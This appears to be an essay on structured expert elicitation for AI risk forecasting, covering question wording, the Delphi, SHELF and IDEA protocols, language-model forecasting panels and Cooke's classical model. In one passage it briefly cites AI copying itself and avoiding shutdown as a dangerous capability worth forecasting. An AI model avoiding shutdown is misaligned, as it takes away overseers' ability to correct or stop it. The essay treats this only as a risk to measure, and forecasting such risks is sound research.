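Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Yet its median and mean are both higher, and with this many respondents, the gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Describing a specific way something could happen can make it seem more likely. Organisers who ask insiders about one route to a dangerous capability should therefore also ask about the capability as a whole, and check that the answers are consistent.

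A survey of 16 or 18 people is too small to split into groups that see different wordings. The organisers can instead show each person both wordings and ask them to explain any difference between their two answers.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Professional forecasters can misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

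Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, worked through the consequences.

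Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scored the answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. If it had scored them by the distance between forecast and outcome, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she thinks most likely. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress.

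The probability of an event would match the expected percentage of panelists who say it happened if the panel were certain to be unanimous and correct. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Virtually all of them will agree on whether it has, so if answers are scored by squared error, someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance should answer 51%. But many people who think an eruption is slightly more likely than not would answer 100%. At least one superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) admitted misreading the institute's question.

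The institute corrected its report within weeks. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but that the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. This is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to ask only about them. titotal suggested asking first for each person's own probability and then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. Organisers could similarly ask insiders two separate questions, whether a model has a capability and whether the company will announce it.

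Bouchard also worried that the "slow" scenario anchored the answers. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Without a second version of the question, nobody can tell how much the scenarios influenced the answers.

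### Splitting a risk into steps

The harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on attackers, defenders and money as well as the model, and few people know about all of these. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the risk into parts that experts can estimate separately. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. It also breaks down the chance of success by the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and taking over an administrator's account.

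To estimate uplift, experts look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that solves it and every easier task more than nine times in ten, but no harder task that reliably. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal gang with full access to that model could write a certain kind of malware. These estimates make it possible to convert a new model's benchmark score into a level of risk without interviewing the experts again.

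Eliciting estimates from experts is slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine scenarios, but nine cybersecurity experts estimated uplift for only one of them. They used a structured group interview called the IDEA protocol, and the work took eight weeks and cost $10,000. To get estimates at scale, the researchers experimented with language models in place of the experts.

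Small errors in estimating each step of an attack can compound. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. An expert who gives each step 70% gets 17%, while one who gives each step 90% gets 59%, which is 3.5 times as high.

Independent errors partly cancel. If five estimates are each too high by a factor of 1.2, their product is too high by a factor of 2.5 (1.2⁵). If each is equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 1.5 (1.2^√5). Insiders who all overrate their company's model will err in the same direction, so averaging more of their estimates won't remove the bias.

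Experts also have to assume at each step that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 95% of the time, while the rest succeed 65% of the time. The overall chance of completing all five steps is 44%. Multiplying the 80% average for each step gives only 33%, because it ignores that the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly skilled. Among those who reach the fifth step, the average chance of success is 90%. Murray and colleagues ask for probabilities that assume success so far, but they treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

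Splitting an estimate into component probabilities makes it easier to check. In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after altering three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is weak evidence because there was only one reviewer, but he would have had much less to object to in a single overall probability.

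### Would a direct question do as well?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that multiplying a chain of estimates improves the answer. He suspected that organisers would do better to show cybersecurity experts the model, describe everything it can do and ask directly how much damage it will cause. He did not think Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were much of a guide to its likely impact. A direct answer can also allow for things the chain leaves out, such as defenders spending more once attacks become costly. Roger still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning.

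The team replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that an older textbook on elicitation cites studies in favour of decomposition. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different attack, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. A chain of narrow questions also shows which step contributes most to the risk. But the team conceded it did not know whether the gains from narrow questions remain once the probabilities are multiplied. It had not compared the two approaches, though it hoped to.

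The team also said that narrow questions make it easier for experts to agree. Roger rightly thought this was a bad reason to use them. If experts agree on the probability of every step but not on the overall probability, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and publishing only the product would hide that disagreement.

The case for asking AI lab researchers a direct question is stronger for the model's capabilities, which they know first-hand, than for damage. Organisers can ask for the overall probability first, so that the chain of steps does not influence it, and then for the probability of each step. If a researcher's direct answer is 30% but the step probabilities multiply to 5%, the chain may be missing a route to the outcome, or the researcher may have misjudged something. Asking the researcher about the gap should help to find out which.

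### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Murray and colleagues describe a similar question by Righetti (2025), which asks how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would grow if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

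This lets each group answer the part it knows about. Suppose insiders think there is a 30% chance that the biology trial will find an uplift of at least ten points. Biosecurity specialists put the chance of a serious attack within two years at 2% if it does and 0.5% if it does not. The overall chance is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 0.95%.

The organisers have to distinguish what is likely if a company delays a release from what the delay causes. A serious incident may be more likely if there is a delay because companies delay the models that worry them, even if the delay itself doesn't cause incidents. To estimate the effect of a delay, the organisers have to ask about the same model with and without one. A forecast about what follows a delay also can't be scored if the company never delays.

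### Choosing questions that could change a decision

In the biology example, the trial would move the specialists' estimate from 0.95% to either 2% or 0.5%. If the company would add safeguards at 1%, the result could change its decision, so the insiders' forecast of that result is worth having. If the company would act only at 5%, neither result would change its decision, and the organisers should find a different question.

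In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find questions about events by 2030 that would most change their beliefs about an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics cared about real demonstrations much more than about theoretical arguments.

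Even so, the institute expected one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Near-term answers may do little to settle arguments about 2100. They can matter much more to a company deciding whether to secure a model before next month's training run, if they are more precise than the "under 50%" box in Anthropic's survey.

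## Interview protocols, from Delphi to IDEA

A well-worded question can still get poor answers if the organisers collect them badly. In Anthropic's Slack polls, staff could see how their colleagues had voted. After the Opus 4.6 survey, the company questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. The Delphi, SHELF and IDEA interview protocols avoid both mistakes. The experts first answer privately, then all of them learn what the others think and can revise their answers. The protocols differ in whether the experts talk to each other and whether they have to agree.

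### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts never meet. A facilitator sends them a question and briefing material, and they reply separately with estimates and reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and asks everyone to answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. The result is usually the median or mean of the final answers.

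Anonymity is Delphi's main attraction. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a 2015 review, names reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods. An engineer at an AI company can contradict the head of research without either knowing the other's identity. In a team of ten, colleagues may still recognise each other's arguments, so the facilitator should paraphrase them.

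Delphi can produce agreement without accuracy. In an early study, RAND's Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 after five questionnaires. Nobody could check whether the final answers were closer to the truth. People may move towards a group's median simply because they have seen it.

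Delphi is also slow. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had a few days of testing before it had to decide what to say about Astra.

### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, brings experts together and asks them to agree on one probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value is. Suppose the experts are forecasting what percentage of an internal hacking test the company's next model will solve. The facilitator gives everyone the same summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible scores, a median, and lower and upper quartiles. The median and quartiles divide the possible scores into four parts that the expert thinks are equally likely to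 contain the actual score.

The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves. After the experts discuss their differences, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The group settles on a curve for this observer, and the facilitator checks it by pointing out what it implies, such as a 5% chance of a score above 70%.

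The imaginary observer makes agreement easier, because nobody has to give up their own opinion. If half the experts expect a score near 20% and half expect 60%, an observer could reasonably take both seriously and draw a wide curve. But someone who sees only that curve can't tell whether the experts disagreed or were all unsure. A company that uses SHELF should therefore publish the private curves too.

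SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator, because the experts argue openly and a senior person can dominate. At an AI company, that person's product launch may depend on the answer. The facilitator can ask junior staff to speak first, but they will still know the senior person is listening. Agreeing on a single curve can also take an hour or more, so SHELF is best for a few important quantities.

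### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that it grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Like SHELF, IDEA includes a discussion, but the experts don't have to agree at the end.

The experts first research the question and answer it privately. They may consult anyone except each other. The facilitator then sends them a graph showing the group's average and each answer under a codename. The experts discuss the answers in a meeting or by email, while the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. Everyone then answers again privately, and the organisers average the second answers.

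Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, since groups gain little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12. They suggest choosing people with varied backgrounds, because experience and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. They advise organisers to withhold background data until the experts have given their first answers, so that they do not anchor on it. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the interviews take another two to six weeks. A company that wants answers within days of testing a new model would need to recruit its panel and write its questions before the model exists.

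For a quantity, IDEA asks each expert four things in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, such as a model crossing a threshold by June, IDEA drops the fourth step, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

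Experts choose different confidence levels, so the organisers rescale their ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If *B* is the best guess, *L* the lowest value, *U* the highest, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the common level, the new limits are

lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Suppose a researcher's best guess for the hacking test is 30%, with a range of 20% to 50% and 60% confidence. At 80% confidence, both sides of the range grow by a third (80/60), so it becomes about 17% to 57%. Here are her answers, under the codename Ash, with those of three imaginary colleagues:

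| Codename | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 17 to 57 |
| Birch | 35 | 45 | 40 | 50% | 32 to 48 |
| Cedar | 10 | 60 | 25 | 90% | 12 to 56 |
| Elm | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80% | 70 to 90 |
| **Average** | | | **44** | | **33 to 63** |

The facilitator asks about the high answer and learns that Elm was counting a task as solved if the model managed it once in ten attempts, while the others assumed a single attempt. Elm changes the best guess to 35 and the range to 25 to 50. The group's average falls to about 33, with a range of 21 to 53.

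Without the discussion, the organisers would have reported a range of 33 to 63, which excludes three of the four best guesses. An average can hide disagreement as much as a SHELF curve can, so Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing everyone's final answers alongside the average.

The rescaling formula is also crude. If Ash's beliefs follow a bell curve on each side of her best guess, her true 80% range is about 15 to 60, and the formula's range of 17 to 57 has only a 74% chance of containing the answer. Hemming and colleagues mainly intend the ranges to start a discussion, and Ash can widen hers in the second round, so the error matters little for that purpose. It matters more if a company uses the upper limit to decide which safeguards it needs.

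### Do the question format and the discussion help?

The main evidence for the four-step question comes from three small studies that Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues published in 2010. They asked epidemiologists, public-health experts and ecologists for ranges and rescaled them to 80% confidence. The ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, though less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, experts were less overconfident with the four-step question than with one that fixed the confidence level in advance. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be very small.

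Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test of the whole protocol in Australia, reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, which worked remotely. Of the 58 people who took part in the second round, 45 changed at least one answer. The groups' averages almost always beat individuals' answers, and both improved after the discussion.

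One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, observers would count on an average two-minute tow behind a boat at one reef. Hemming and colleagues show a group whose average guess fell from 10.16 before discussion to 0.32 after it. The true answer was 0.14. Nearly all of the original error came from one person. Everyone else had guessed 0.5 or less, so the median would have been at most 0.5 without any discussion.

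The outlier was probably a mistake, because when the reef study's participants discussed the same question, one of them admitted to writing 60 by mistake and corrected it to 0.6. Two of the 14 questions also turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. Discussion is clearly a good way to catch such errors. It is less clear how much discussion improves the judgement of experts who already understand the question, because every group in the reef study had one, and some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look a few weeks later.

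Facilitators shouldn't let the most confident person lead the discussion. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to predict whether repeat studies would confirm social-science findings, cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

### Uses on AI

Murray and colleagues used IDEA for their 2025 model of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts gave a most likely value and a range for each part of the model. The team fitted a distribution to each answer, then repeatedly drew a random value from each distribution and combined the values to calculate total damage. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives the chance of exceeding any given amount of damage, which is more useful than a single total.

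IDEA's standard question doesn't specify whether a "best guess" is the most likely value, the median or the mean. These can differ greatly for damage from cyberattacks, because a few enormous losses raise the mean far above the most likely value. Organisers who plan to fit distributions should tell the experts which of the three they want.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour IDEA workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that such a system first appears in the US by 2035. The forecasters averaged 28%, the policy experts 40%, and the whole group 34%. The participants' average 90% range was 11% to 61%.

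The organisers chose IDEA over Delphi because they thought agreement was unlikely on such a complex question and would give a false sense of certainty. They were right not to force it, because the discussion hardly changed anyone's answer, and participants' first answers explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. The organisers also provided data on 35 past American innovations, but these supported very different estimates depending on which comparison seemed most apt. The government had led 23% of past AI developments and 78% of megaprojects.

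A discussion between insiders may achieve more because they can learn from what each other has seen. One researcher may have seen a model fail at long tasks, while another has seen it break into a hardened browser. This works only if the company lets them share what they know. If it restricts some results to a few teams, the organisers could hold separate discussions or give everyone a summary that the company has cleared.

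IDEA can also help a company decide what to ask about. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, 33 participants, with backgrounds ranging from philosophy to the armed forces, proposed issues involving AI and human enhancement. They scored the issues anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. AI lab researchers could do the same with dangerous capabilities that their company doesn't yet test for.

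Delphi can handle much larger groups. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming organisations continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

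These figures are far higher than the 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the Delphi study defined catastrophe much more broadly. It counted financial losses of more than $100 billion, while the institute's definition requires the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. They describe the averages as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

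Taken together, the 24 answers may also be too high. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴), even with safeguards. The answers actually imply a lower chance because the categories overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Asking the experts for the chance of any AI catastrophe would show whether they accept what their separate answers imply.

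### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz replaced Delphi's human experts with five simulated experts from different backgrounds, all played by a language model. Each simulated expert gives an estimate, a range and reasons. A model acting as facilitator summarises the answers without attributing them, and the simulated experts answer again. The organisers can change the question or the evidence and rerun the process cheaply, which is rarely possible with people.

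Lorenz and Fritz checked the panel's estimates against known answers from three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. For panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlations between the estimates and the true rates were 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

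These tests used only one round of answers, so they don't show whether the exchange of views, the distinctive part of Delphi, improved anything. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The panels relied heavily on knowing which AI models they were judging. Without the agents' names or a description of the benchmark, the correlation on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Naming the agents restored most of the accuracy, but describing the benchmark hardly helped. An unreleased model has no public record, so a panel would know little about it unless the company supplied the evidence. On another benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is usually the case that matters most to people asking about dangerous capabilities.

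Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts: two on AI-assisted cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, although this doesn't show that either was right. They differed most on distant projections and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain.

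In the ransomware study, the simulated and human panels consistently disagreed. Lorenz and Fritz read the simulated experts' reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question. When they clarified it and ran the panel again, the answers became consistent. This suggests that simulated panels are useful for finding flaws in a question before asking busy lab researchers to answer it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a public dashboard launched in September 2026 and updated weekly, reports the median forecast of four language models. These are the highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

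At launch, AIRO's forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050, compared with the human panel's 0.3% and 2% for similar questions. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. AIRO's 2030 forecast rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed faster AI progress than expected, defined as an index score six months later that the model had given only a one in four chance of being exceeded.

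The case for trusting AIRO comes from the models' record on other questions. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. But a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if they are worse. These results are good evidence that the best models can forecast ordinary events, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast catastrophes, for which there are almost no outcomes to score.

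Language models searching the web lack an insider's private information. Before OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, they could not have found Astra's unpublished test results. This makes them useful as a baseline. If a simulated panel gives a 10% chance that a company's next model will pass an uplift trial and the company's researchers say 40%, the organisers can ask what the researchers know that the public doesn't. The researchers may have seen an unpublished result, or they may just be more worried or more impressed by their own work.

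A company could run a simulated panel on its own secure servers and give it internal test results. The panel would still miss anything researchers had noticed but never written down. If the company used its most capable model for the panel, that model might be judging how dangerous it is.

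## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA help experts give considered answers, but they don't show whose answers to believe. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to find out, which Cooke later named the classical model. Experts answer the target questions along with seed questions, whose answers are unknown to them but which the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then combine the answers to the target questions, giving more weight to experts who did better on the seed questions.

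The classical model is named after classical hypothesis testing because the organisers treat each expert as a hypothesis and check how well the data support it. Volcanologists and reactor-safety analysts have used the model for decades, and others have applied it to melting ice sheets, food poisoning and invasive fish.

### From quantiles to weights

For each seed question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall in these intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten seed questions, the expected numbers of true values in the intervals are therefore 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

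The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If there are *N* seeds, *p* is the expected share of true values in an interval and *s* is the actual share, the organisers first calculate

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

adding up over the four intervals and counting an empty interval as zero. The sum is the relative information between the actual and expected shares. It is zero when they match and grows as they diverge.

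*T* also varies by chance. If the expert's quantiles are accurate and the seeds are independent, *T* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a value drawn from this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's *T*. A score near zero means an accurate expert would rarely do so badly by chance.

Here are two imaginary researchers, codenamed Fir and Hazel, who each answered ten seeds:

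| | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile | *T* | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Fir | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hazel | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

For Fir, *T* is 20 × (2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89. His score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of true values in each interval. For Hazel, *T* is 20 × (2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)) = 15.01.

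Six of Hazel's ten 90% ranges missed the true value, so she is overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2018) calculate in *Expert Elicitation* that an expert with accurate 90% ranges has a 7% chance of missing three or more times in ten, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Hazel's medians look fine, with five true values above them and five below, so she would have done well if the organisers had asked only for best guesses.

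The calibration score includes little penalty for excessive caution. If a researcher's ranges are so wide that all ten true values fall inside them, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55. The classical model therefore includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

To calculate it for one seed, the organisers find the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% of its width at each end. If *r* is the share of this extended range that an interval covers, the expert's information score is

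*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*).

Suppose a seed question is what percentage of a hacking test a model solved, and the extended range runs from 5% to 65%. Fir's quantiles are 20%, 35% and 50%, so each of his four intervals covers a quarter of the range and his information score is 0.37. Hazel's quantiles are closer together, at 30%, 35% and 40%, and her score is 1.31. The organisers average each expert's scores over all the seeds.

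An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If Fir's and Hazel's average information scores are also 0.37 and 1.31, the products are 0.305 and 0.0024, so Fir gets 99.2% of the weight and Hazel 0.8%. Her ranges are a third as wide as his, but this hardly helps her. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. He designed the model this way so that nobody could make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

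The organisers also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they try each possible value, pool the remaining experts and score the pool on the seeds as if it were another expert. They keep the value that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. Any cut-off between Fir's and Hazel's scores would remove Hazel.

Weighting experts by their test scores can leave very few of them with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, a single expert received all the weight when each expert's weight was held constant across questions. A company that weights its panel this way may end up using only one researcher's probabilities.

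The weights can also exaggerate differences between good experts. With many seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1. Two such experts therefore have an even chance of getting scores that differ by more than a factor of two, just by luck. The scores are much better at identifying poorly calibrated experts than at ranking well-calibrated ones.

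### Real experts' scores

Many people are like Hazel. Of 320 experts in the same 33 studies, only 87 had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Most panels had at least one good performer, but about a fifth had nobody above 0.05.

One of these studies estimated the damage invasive species had done to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the 2006 fish catch, and US agencies published the true values only after the interviews. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and seven of the nine received no weight. The pool of the other two scored 0.93 on the seed questions, compared with 0.044 for a pool that weighted all nine equally. The two pools gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

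Having experts rate each other is easier than testing them but works less well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which peer ratings correlated with publications and years of experience, but not with performance. At an AI company, peer ratings would probably give more weight to senior staff.

### Does weighting by performance improve the answers?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 45 studies, and performance weighting did better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, and that it measured success by the product of calibration and information, the same formula that determines the weights. These choices favor performance weighting, as they would almost any method tested on the questions and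 formula used to fit it.

In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen ran a tougher test, in which he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing one. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies he examined. A method no better than equal weighting would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found a significant advantage for performance weighting in an analysis of 28 studies, but none in a second analysis of 40.

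Cooke replied that removing one seed question at a time is biased against performance weighting. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) gives the example of two experts who put a coin's chance of heads at 80% and 20%. If ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, and the organisers weight the experts by how likely their forecasts made the results, the experts get equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%.

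When the organisers remove one tail, the remaining five heads and four tails favour the 80% expert by four to one, so the pooled forecast for heads rises to 68%. They then test this forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse when they remove a head. Over ten tosses, the pool appears worse than equal weighting by a factor of (0.5/0.32)¹⁰, or nearly 90.

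The bias is real, but the weights would also do some harm in a fair test. On new tosses of a fair coin, the same lopsided forecasts would be wrong only half of the time, and the pool would typically be worse than equal weighting by a factor of about two. Real weights can be just as unstable. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, removing one of the 23 seed questions could raise an expert's weight from 23% to 59% or cut it to zero.

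Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani avoided the problem by splitting the seed questions in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the rest to compare the pools. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies. Cooke reports that its combined score was on average 2.46 times as high, while a later paper gives 2.25. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth in 74% of predictions, which matters because the classical model doesn't directly reward accurate medians.

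*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied corrected code to 33 newer studies. It focused on splits that used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, because weights based on fewer were unstable. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts.

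| Test | Studies | Performance weighting won | Average ratio of combined scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clemen, removing one seed at a time | 14 | 9 (64%) | Not given |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 62 | 45 (73%) | 2.25 or 2.46 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of seeds to set weights | 33 | 26 (79%) | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% of seeds to set weights | 49, including most or all of the 33 | 42 (86%) | 1.63 |

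Performance weighting outperforms equal weighting too often for chance to explain, but its advantage comes from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43 on seed questions not used to set the weights, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss small relative to the information gained, which is reasonable because a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. A company that chooses safeguards according to the 95% quantile may still prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

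The ratio also varied widely between studies. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seeds to set the weights, it was 7.5 in one study and 0.44 in another. The number of experts and the number of seeds didn't predict which studies would benefit from weighting, but the quality of the best expert did. The average ratio was 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it was not. There is therefore little point in weighting a panel's experts if none of them does well on the seeds.

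The cut-off may do more harm than good. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 questions with known answers and then new questions. Without a cut-off, performance weighting reduced errors by 16% to 19% compared with equal weighting. With the optimised cut-off, the change in errors ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. The experts were simulated, but the finding makes sense because a cut-off can leave only one or two people with any weight, which discards useful information from the others.

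A theoretical argument for keeping the cut-off is that it makes the weights act as a proper scoring rule when there are very many seed questions. Ten are too few for this to mean much, and an AI company could reasonably calculate the results with and without the cut-off.

### Why not use the Brier score?

Cooke objects to the seemingly simpler test of averaging experts' Brier scores over individual questions. In his example, two forecasters each give the probability of rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given a 15% chance, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above.

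The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.168. These forecasts separate every wet day from every dry one, and anyone who knew this would find them far more useful, though Cooke thinks nobody should base decisions on such forecasts. Similarly, a researcher who said "55%" only about events that went on to happen would be very valuable on a panel.

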